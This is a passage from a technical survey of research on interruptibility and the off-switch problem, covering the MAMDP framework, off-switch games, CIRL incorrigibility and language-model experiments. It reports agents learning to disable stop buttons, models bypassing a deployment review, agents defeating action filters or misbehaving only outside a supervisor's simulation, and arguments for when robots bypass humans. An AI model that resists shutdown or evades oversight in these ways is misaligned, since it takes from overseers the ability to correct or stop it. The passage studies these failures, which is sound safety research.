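The theorem's argument works only when $n = 1$, because every reward after the first depends on what the agent did next, including any forced moves. With a larger $n$, Rainbow becomes partly on-policy. The team saw this with the whisky, which Rainbow quickly learned to avoid when $n$ was 3.

In the corridor, this setting probably mattered less. If we ignore discounting, an interruption lowers the three-step target for entering the tile by 2, because the agent loses two steps of progress. The average reduction over all episodes is 1, which is less than the 4 that the agent loses by pressing the button. So three-step returns alone probably would not have made Rainbow press the button, though much longer ones could have.

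So the experiment supports the theorem's prediction for a neural network, at least in one small environment, but only after the team made the theorem's premises hold.

### The cart-pole notebooks

Richard Möhn (rmoehn on LessWrong) ran the cart-pole experiments whose measurements Armstrong criticized. In cart-pole, the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Möhn used Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each reward back to many earlier steps at once. Both algorithms estimated values as weighted sums of fixed features.

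Möhn originally reported in *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* that interruptions on the right made the cart spend four to six times as much time left of center with Sarsa(λ), and two to three times as much with Q-learning. Möhn has since marked that notebook "Outdated". Besides the counting problem that Armstrong found, the numbers varied a lot between runs, and in some runs the interrupted cart spent a larger share of its time right of center than the uninterrupted one.

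In a revised notebook, Möhn fixed the known flaws and collected ten times as much data. Interruptions moved the cart's average position from −0.056 to −0.116 with Sarsa(λ), and from −0.074 to −0.160 with Q-learning. These shifts are small compared with the standard deviation of the positions, which was 0.4 to 0.5. Möhn drew no firm conclusion.

Taken at face value, the results show Q-learning shifting more than Sarsa(λ), the opposite of what the theorem would suggest. But the notebooks didn't test the theorem, because an interruption ended the episode instead of handing control to another policy, which gives Q-learning a reason to avoid interruptions too. Möhn listed a test with Orseau and Armstrong's own interruption scheme as future work.

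### Riedl and Harrison's simulated continuation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, showed that an agent trained with plain Q-learning can learn to disable a stop button. In their own gridworld, the agent earned 10 per step on one square and lost 1 per step elsewhere. A simulated human sometimes pressed the button and steered the agent away from the square by remote control, like the warehouse supervisor who carries the robot indoors. The agent then lost reward until it had walked back. When this happened during training, the agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the square, for a total reward of 9,945.

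When the interruptions began only after training, the agent did not disable the button, although its reward fell to 5,655. An optimal policy for the interrupted environment would have disabled it, but during training a detour to the button would not have increased the agent's reward.

Riedl and Harrison's remedy is to connect the agent to a simulation while the human has control. The simulation keeps giving reward, so the agent doesn't learn that being interrupted reduces its reward. When the human gives up control, a copy of the agent with learning switched off moves the real body back to a rewarding square before the original reconnects. With this method, the agent received the maximum reward of 9,967 and left the button alone.

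The agent always learned to disable the button in a version without the walk back, where the button was nearer the rewarding square and there was no penalty for being elsewhere. Riedl and Harrison offered no formal proof, and they noted that the method is not guaranteed to work against an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

### Language models on the off-switch task

Two papers from 2026 put language models in the same corridor. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models the grid as text. The prompt told the model which symbol it was and listed the four possible moves, but mentioned no goal, reward or safety rule. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao reported average scores:

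| Model | Hidden performance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |

With the shorter limit, an agent that always takes the direct route has a performance of 42 and an expected reward of −4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to both, as a safely interruptible agent would, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, got stuck and concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

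The two GPT models' low scores mean that they often failed to reach the goal. The scores are not evidence that the models resisted interruption, because a model that pressed the button every time and then reached the goal would score 38 in both columns.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt described the layout and how moves work and included the instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently," but it left out the safety aim. Each model planned its whole route in one reply. Each test had three rounds of three episodes, and Gallego repeated it with three random seeds.

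In the uninterrupted episodes that Gallego scored, Claude took the twelve-step route through the button whether it was given the plain instruction, prompted to reason step by step, or allowed to rewrite its own instructions after seeing its rewards. Gallego then added a warning whenever Claude stepped on the button, telling it only that the action was dangerous. After one round, Claude had written itself a rule to avoid the button's square, and it ended up taking the eight-step route with every seed. False warnings on half of the harmless steps did not change this result. Claude's rule describes the square as "a dangerous hazard" and doesn't mention letting people interrupt the agent, so it might not help with a different off switch.

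Gemini's results are too noisy to show an effect of the warnings. Its median return was 14 with the warnings and 13 or 14 without them. A return of 14 is the average of one direct run worth 42 and two interrupted runs that counted as 0. Even without the warnings, Gemini pressed the button at most once in any final round.

Both models did circumvent interruption in a version of the task without a grid. In this version, a software agent could either send its code to a review that halted deployment half the time or bypass the review. With the plain instruction, Gallego recorded five bypass warnings in every final round of five episodes, for both models and all seeds. When the models received the warnings as feedback, both stopped bypassing the review.

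A2C pressed the button because training had repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. The language models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so their choices came from earlier training and the text in their context. In one of Gallego's runs, Claude pressed the button in all three episodes of the first round, before it had seen any reward from the task. Theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa can't be used to predict such a choice.

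The incentive may also have differed. Interrupted episodes returned 0 in Gallego's results instead of −100, and they are described as "zero-step failures" in one of Claude's rules. Interruptions therefore seem to have ended episodes before the agent moved. If so, the agent could not have prevented them by pressing the button.

Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning (GRPO), but on four other gridworlds. In one of them, a shortcut carries a penalty that the agent sees only when a supervisor is present. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 but a hidden performance of only about 25. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models settling on the shortcut before they had tried the safe route. Neither paper trained a language model with reinforcement learning on the off-switch task, so it is unknown whether one would learn to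 press the button as A2C did.

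## Langlois and Everitt on why algorithms respond differently to interruption

In the off-switch corridor, Rainbow headed straight for the goal and A2C pressed the button. The DeepMind team attributed the difference to Rainbow learning off-policy and A2C learning on-policy. Langlois and Everitt explained it better by examining the equations that the algorithms try to solve. Several of these equations have the same solution in an ordinary MDP but different solutions when somebody can override the agent's actions.

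### The modified-action MDP

An ordinary MDP assumes that the agent always takes the action it chooses. Langlois and Everitt dropped that assumption by adding a function to the model, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. They called the result a modified-action MDP, or MAMDP. The agent's own policy $\pi$ is its *virtual policy*, and what it actually does is its *empirical policy*, $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. If the two are always equal, the MAMDP is an ordinary MDP.

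Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme fits this model when interruptions depend only on the current state. But $P_A$ takes the whole policy as an input, so it can also represent a supervisor who runs the policy in a simulator or inspects the activations of the agent's neural network before letting it proceed. It covers accidents too, such as a damaged motor.

An agent that loses reward through overrides could steer towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an *adversarial state incentive*. The agent could also change its current behaviour to avoid triggering the override, or make its policy look acceptable to an inspector. They call the incentive to do this an *adversarial policy incentive*. They mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to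 produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

### Three objectives

The most direct objective is reward maximization:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \Pi = \pi\Bigr].$$

The rewards here are those the agent receives with overrides included, so the solution is an optimal policy for the MAMDP. Evolution strategies optimize this objective by testing whole policies and favoring those with the highest returns. They adapt fully to overrides and have both adversarial incentives.

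Q-learning pursues Bellman optimality:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a).$$

$P_A$ does not appear in these equations. They are identical to the equations for the MDP without overrides and have the same solution, so the agent acts as if its choices always went through and has neither adversarial incentive. This proof extends Orseau and Armstrong's result about Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy in any way.

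Sarsa instead works with the value of its current policy:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_\pi(s',a').$$

The objective is to find a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values $Q_\pi$. In an ordinary MDP such a policy is optimal, so all three objectives agree. In a MAMDP, the equation for $Q_\pi$ is ambiguous because the next action $a'$ could come from either the virtual policy or the empirical one.

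If $a'$ comes from the virtual policy, $P_A$ drops out again and the solution is the same as Q-learning's. If it comes from the empirical policy, the equation becomes

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')}\, Q_\pi(s',a').$$

These values correctly account for interruptions at future steps. But $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of actually taking action $a$, so the agent picks the action with the highest value as if nobody would override it this time. Suppose "fast" is worth 3 and "slow" is worth 2, and a filter turns "fast" into "stop", worth 0, nine times out of ten. The agent still chooses "fast" and earns 0.3 on average. So this objective creates an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. The state incentive was enough to keep the Sarsa robot inside the warehouse, because the supervisor interrupts it one step after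 it decides to go out.

The empirical version may have no solution at all. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state, three actions and a discount rate of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, but if the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the supervisor substitutes action 2. As long as the policy sometimes picks action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so a greedy policy should pick it every time. Once the policy does so, the override makes action 3 worth only −0.8 and action 1 is better, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values. An agent that still explores never triggers the override, so it would first encounter the override when somebody switched exploration off.

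Langlois and Everitt did not work out when a stable solution exists. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related 2021 result by Bell and colleagues. Agents that learn action values may fail to converge to an optimal policy if rewards or transitions depend directly on the agent's policy.

### Two versions of Sarsa

The two readings of the policy-value equation give two algorithms. *Virtual Sarsa* draws $a'$ from the virtual policy and is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa. *Empirical Sarsa* draws $a'$ from the empirical policy and is ordinary Sarsa.

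Langlois and Everitt classify both Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa as on-policy. Yet Virtual Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy, while Empirical Sarsa does not. They also classify evolution strategies as on-policy, though these behave differently from either version of Sarsa. They therefore rejected the on-policy/off-policy division as a predictor of how an algorithm responds to interruption.

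This correction depends partly on how "on-policy" is defined. If it means learning the value of the behavior actually followed, Virtual Sarsa stops being on-policy once overrides begin. The DeepMind team's explanation is then right about Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, though it still doesn't distinguish Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies. Asking which next action the update uses is more informative, and anyone can check that in the code.

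### The convergence theorems

Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge with probability 1 to $Q^*$ for the MDP without overrides, and that Empirical Sarsa converges to the solution of its own equation, if there is one. For both versions of Sarsa, convergence also requires the policy to become greedy in the limit.

All three theorems assume that the learner keeps a table and that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. Only actions the agent actually takes count, so Orseau and Armstrong had to let it sometimes disobey.

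The theorem for Empirical Sarsa is too strong as stated, because it implies that any solution is unique. The proof assumes that the learner's current table and the solution lead to the same next action, which can be false when overrides depend on what the policy does in other states. Suppose an agent can stop for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a second state, where the task gives a reward of 1. If the agent's policy is to stop, the supervisor blocks the task and the reward there is 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9 under the policy of continuing and 0 under the policy of stopping. Both policies are greedy with respect to their own values, so Empirical Sarsa has two solutions. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't have this problem, and neither does Empirical Sarsa if the chance of an override depends only on the state.

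### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on the off-switch corridor and the whisky gridworld. In the whisky gridworld, a flask stands on the direct path to the goal. The agent should walk around it, because drinking makes most of its later moves random.

To make learning easier, Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid from six squares by three to four by two. Random moves cost less on a small grid, so they biased these moves away from the goal. The fourth algorithm was UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed to cope with noisy returns. The table shows what the trained policies were most likely to do at the first point where the routes divide:

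| Algorithm | Objective | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reward maximization | Yes | No |

These results match the theory. The main text reports $10^8$ training steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but the appendix gives $10^7$ steps and 10 runs. Langlois's *MAMDP Experiments*, the code released with the paper, also uses 10 runs.

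The off-switch runs did not meet the conditions of the theorems. Langlois and Everitt fixed the step size at 0.1 because a step size of $1/n$ made the learners extremely slow to learn the downside of endless interruption. With a fixed step size, the estimates are not guaranteed to converge. Late in training, Virtual Sarsa's average probability of disabling the switch rose again, and individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt thought the fixed step size was probably the cause. This behavior makes Virtual Sarsa's "No" the least certain entry in the table.

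No algorithm got both tasks right because the tasks call for opposite responses. The agent should disregard the interruption but account for the drunkenness, and each algorithm either accounts for overrides or doesn't. A designer can get around this by choosing what the learner records. If the learner records the move it chose while drunk rather than the random move that replaced it, drunkenness becomes part of the environment's transition probabilities and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. This requires the override to depend only on the state and the chosen action.

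In a third task, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and forced the agent to abort the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward function during the simulation. In all 100 runs of $10^7$ steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught, while Empirical Sarsa chose an unsupervised simulated task and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

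### Departing from reward maximization

Langlois and Everitt concluded that many reinforcement learning algorithms "systematically deviate from reward maximization" when the agent's actions may differ from its choices. They contrasted this with the common assumption, for which they cited Omohundro, that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximizing behavior.

In the third task, the code's tie-breaking started Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa on the policy the supervisor wanted, which earned close to 2. Further training moved Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa to a policy that earned close to −3, and they stayed there.

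These agents did maximize reward, but for an environment without the supervisor. A theorem about optimal policies can therefore still describe them if one applies it to the MDP that the algorithm effectively solves, not the one the agent is in. Langlois and Everitt thought designers could exploit this by deliberately blinding an agent to its off switch. They thought the agents that kept getting caught were arguably preferable, because they made the flaw in the reward function obvious. But such an agent also won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

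In the MAMDP paper, Langlois and Everitt read the adversarial incentives off influence diagrams, which are graphs of what causes what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which Everitt co-wrote, discusses a diagram from a different paper that can plausibly be read in two ways, leading to opposite conclusions about an agent's incentives. It lists the MAMDP paper among the applications of the method that this ambiguity puts in doubt. It also redraws the MAMDP diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent observes the override before acting. The MAMDP paper's propositions and convergence theorems don't rely on the diagrams.

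### Policy gradients

Large language models learn from reinforcement mainly through policy gradients, and the MAMDP paper has only one experiment with these, in an appendix. Three actions pay 1, 0 and −1, but the override reverses the agent's preferences:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-3\pi(b)}}.$$

The more probable the policy makes an action, the less often it happens. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1, so they averaged −0.46. Empirical Sarsa did no better than the others because there are no later steps here. The evolution strategy put nearly all its probability on the two worse actions and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, split its choices about evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

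The difference probably depends partly on which action the learner records. Later overrides change the rewards that a policy-gradient algorithm learns from, so the algorithm adapts to them. If the learner records the action it chose, the current override also becomes part of the environment, and the algorithm adapts to that too. If the learner instead records the action that replaced its choice, it credits its policy with an action the policy didn't choose.

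Recording the replacement action can harm learning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) trained agents for a strategy game in which a mask rules out invalid moves. Updating the policy as if the mask did not exist worked clearly worse in the full game than building the mask into the policy's action probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a similar problem with filters that make the agent resample until it picks a safe action. Policy gradients may then settle on a suboptimal policy even if the filter is never wrong about safety.

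Later work on safety filters, which replace dangerous actions during training, often records the action the agent chose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) says on-policy algorithms require this, but warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO this way so that the policy can adapt to interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes the opposite risk, that a policy unaware of the filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, much like the Q-learning agent that kept getting caught.

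*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, using five deep learning algorithms, two of them forms of PPO, with ten random seeds each. When the filter substituted a random safe action, recording the substitute gave less reward than recording the agent's choice. Adding a penalty for every override gave the most reward and the fewest overrides. These figures average over on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they don't test the MAMDP predictions for either kind. They suggest, however, that neural networks can learn to avoid overrides when the reward favors it, which is useful with a safety filter but is the original problem with a stop button.

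Policy-gradient training can partly exclude the steps on which somebody overrides the agent. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended the MAMDP to agents that see only part of their environment, and used PPO to train simulated drones that a supervisor sometimes took over. Overridden steps did not directly change the probability of any action, but the critic, which estimates future reward, still learned from every step, including the overridden ones.

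That would not make an agent ignore interruptions. In the invented warehouse, the robot would learn to carry boxes when outside, because the forced walks back would no longer count against carrying. But the critic's value for being outside would still average interrupted and uninterrupted trips. Going outside would have a lower value than sorting, as it does under Sarsa, so the robot would stay indoors.

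The drones could not learn such avoidance, because their training interruptions came at random times regardless of what they did. Conrad and colleagues were studying a different problem, which arises because their networks, unlike tabular Q-learning, have a memory. After a supervisor had flown the drone for a while, the altered memory made collisions more likely once the network was back in control. The best of their redesigned networks reduced these collisions by 74%.

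For language-model agents, the learner normally records the text the model itself produced. If a monitor blocks a command, the refusal becomes part of the environment's response and can affect the reward for the whole attempt. This setup resembles reward maximization more than Q-learning. If the model sometimes got around the monitor and earned more reward by doing so, training would reinforce that behavior.

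Even so, policy gradients respond differently from an evolution strategy to some overrides. In the task with the simulating supervisor, behaving well in simulation never brings a reward in the simulated episode. A policy-gradient learner with separate probabilities for each state would therefore never be trained to behave well there, and should learn to exploit the flaw in simulation, like Empirical Sarsa. A large network uses the same weights in both settings, so training on the real task could also change how it behaves in simulation, in a direction that the MAMDP results don't predict.

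## The off-switch game and the assumptions behind it

Q-learning tolerates interruptions because its value estimates leave them out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that takes its off switch fully into account and still has a reason not to disable it. The robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is, so if the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns something about what she wants.

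### Why deferring is never worse

The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. This yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits. The human then either allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

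A rational human allows the action if $U \ge 0$ and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring therefore yields $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, the inequality is strict and deferring is the only optimal choice.

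Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $6 - 8 = -2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to the human yields 6 on average, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

The argument works only if the human's decision depends on $U$. If the switch were pressed at random, the expected utility of deferring would be a weighted average of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

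People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, deferring yields

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20\,e = 6 - 14e.$$

This falls to zero at $e = 3/7$, or about 43%. With a less reliable human, the robot does better by switching itself off. A robot that is more confident in its action tolerates much less error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring stops paying at |
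|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | $6 - 14e$ | $e \approx 43\%$ |
| 0.9 | 7 | $9 - 11e$ | $e \approx 18\%$ |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | $e \approx 2\%$ |
| 1 | 10 | $10 - 10e$ | $e = 0$ |

In the last three rows, a robot that stops deferring doesn't switch itself off. It bypasses the human and acts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a human who errs less often when more is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and let the robot's belief about $U$ be a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the next-best option is then

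$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

Deferring is worth more when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's decision responds more strongly to $U$. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost if her corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

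A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then produce less value. In simulations of the off-switch game, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A robot that is certain and wrong

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, when it is actually worth −20 in 40% of cases. It values acting at 10 and deferring at $10 - 10e$, so it bypasses the human if it thinks there is any chance she will make a mistake. She then gets −2 on average instead of 6. If the robot believes she never errs, it is indifferent, and whether the off switch works depends on how it breaks ties.

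No observation can change a probability of 1, so this robot would also regard any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot that estimates human utilities with a machine-learning model risks disabling its off switch if the model doesn't account for its own uncertainty.

### What training would have to produce

The theorem applies to a robot that has a correct prior and a correct model of the human's decisions, and uses them to compute its best response to her. It doesn't show how to produce such a robot.

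In a game this simple, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach a robot to defer without giving it any beliefs about utility, if the reward equaled the human's true utility. Deferring would then earn 6 on average, more than the other options, so training would reinforce it. But the game is about a human who cannot write down her utility function. Suppose the designer's reward overlooks the harm and gives 10 for every completed action. Acting without deferring then earns 10, while deferring earns only 6 on average because the human blocks 40% of the attempts, so training would teach the robot to bypass her.

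A designer could train a robot like the one in the theorem by varying the human's goal across episodes, scoring the robot on each episode's goal, and hiding that goal from the robot. The robot would have to infer the goal from what the human does. This works only if the training goals resemble those of the people the robot later serves, the simulated humans behave like real ones, and the learning algorithm finds something close to the best response.

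### Errors in the robot's model

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a human and a robot share a reward function that depends on something only the human knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a robot can be uncertain about the human's preferences and still ignore her.

In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky option is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The faulty robot doesn't know $\theta$, but it believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so nothing the human does to reveal $\theta$ can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$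 is 1, and the human loses 50. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to shut down on command, which raised the best average result to 0.9. This failed when the robot could avoid the state in which the command works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down made even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. Giving it a reward exactly equal to what it expected to lose worked if avoiding the button carried a small penalty, but not if it brought a small benefit.

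The off-switch theorem assumes a correct prior and a correct reward function, so it doesn't cover cases where either is wrong. An off switch is meant for times when something else has gone wrong, so Carey wanted shutdown to depend on one small, verified part of the system instead of on the whole prior and reward function.

### How much obedience is desirable

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. They proved that with a correct model, the optimal robot does at least as well as one that obeys every order. If the human sometimes errs, the optimal robot sometimes disobeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one.

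The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of deference is a feature (Milli and colleagues) or a bug (Carey). But Milli and colleagues also found that errors in the robot's model could make disobedience harmful. A robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. If the model included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommended erring towards a more complex model.

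They also suggested a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own inference from each order would have led it to obey. If it would have obeyed too rarely, its model is probably missing features, so it stays obedient. Carey responded to such proposals by arguing that a system that allows for some kinds of error remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

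One result favors a policy that is not optimal. A robot can infer preferences by maximum likelihood, picking those that make the human's orders most probable and ignoring its prior. Such a robot is at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot that infers preferences. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, whereas the optimal robot's actions can change.

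### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. This objection is called the "problem of fully updated deference", after a page on the website Arbital. In the table above, as the robot's confidence rises from 60% to 99%, the human error rate it tolerates falls from 43% to 2%. Even if the human never makes mistakes, the benefit of asking falls from 6 to 0.2, so a small delay could outweigh it.

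In the model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her utility, but a robot may also have other ways to learn what she wants. Suppose it could disable the switch, study her past behavior until it knew $U$, and only then decide. This would yield 6 on average, while deferring to a human who sometimes errs yields $6 - 14e$. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this incentive to disable the switch.

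The human loses nothing when the robot stops deferring if its set of hypotheses included her actual utility and it has learned that utility. If the set didn't include her utility, more evidence may make the robot confident in a wrong hypothesis, and it will then stop deferring when she most needs the switch.

### When the human and the robot know different things

The game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has obtained a program to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

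| Human's system | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to allow the program only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So the optimal assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

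If the assistant could tell the human everything it knew, it could always defer without loss. But partial improvements in information or communication can make it defer less. In a variant with three system versions, giving the human more precise information raised the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3 but made the optimal assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

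These results also concern optimal policies. Garber and colleagues proved that finding an optimal pair of policies is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can find one efficiently in general. They noted that learning algorithms that miss the optimum may behave differently, and they left open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Agents that avoid information

The inequality behind the off-switch theorem is closely related to a result by I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines that result's assumptions, which are that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. Designers might want to build such cautious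 agents.

Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so a real system would have to approximate it. Neth argues that an agent that assigns any probability to updating incorrectly should refuse free information in at least one situation. This removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that robots would often refuse to consult people.

Neth's objection about misleading signals is easier to apply. Suppose an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with all values equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the assistant mishears a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her answers, asking yields $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$. Booking without asking is therefore better once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

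Neth assumes for the sake of argument that it makes sense to describe AI agents by such decision rules, but notes that nothing in the transformer architecture of today's language models obviously corresponds to them.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained neural networks to solve a much larger game of this kind, in which an assistant helps a human build a house in a world like the video game Minecraft. Only the human can see the plan. There are about $10^{400}$ possible plans, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change either of them makes and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

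Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, the policy-gradient method discussed earlier, together with a simulated human that imitated real players. They then tested it on 1,000 houses with plans it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | Human actions per house | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 191 | 7.2% |
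| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |

An optimal assistant would have helped, but the assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's actions and on a plan the assistant couldn't see. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points, so the assistant stopped doing either.

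One of their attempted fixes, meant to help training, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. This removed the shared reward that the theory depends on. They warned that the fix could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. One part of its network predicts the plan and another predicts the human's next action. A search procedure uses these predictions to choose actions during training, and the network learns to imitate the search. After training, the assistant did as well without the search.

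Real people rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate one. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest.

So finite training can produce an agent that treats human actions as evidence about a hidden goal, although a standard algorithm failed at this. The conditions were favorable, since the designers had a full description of every goal in training and drew the test houses from the same collection as the training houses. The game had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would accept being turned off.

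### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In an off-switch game, the robot's concern for the human gives it a reason to accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made much more general assumptions about an agent's preferences. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

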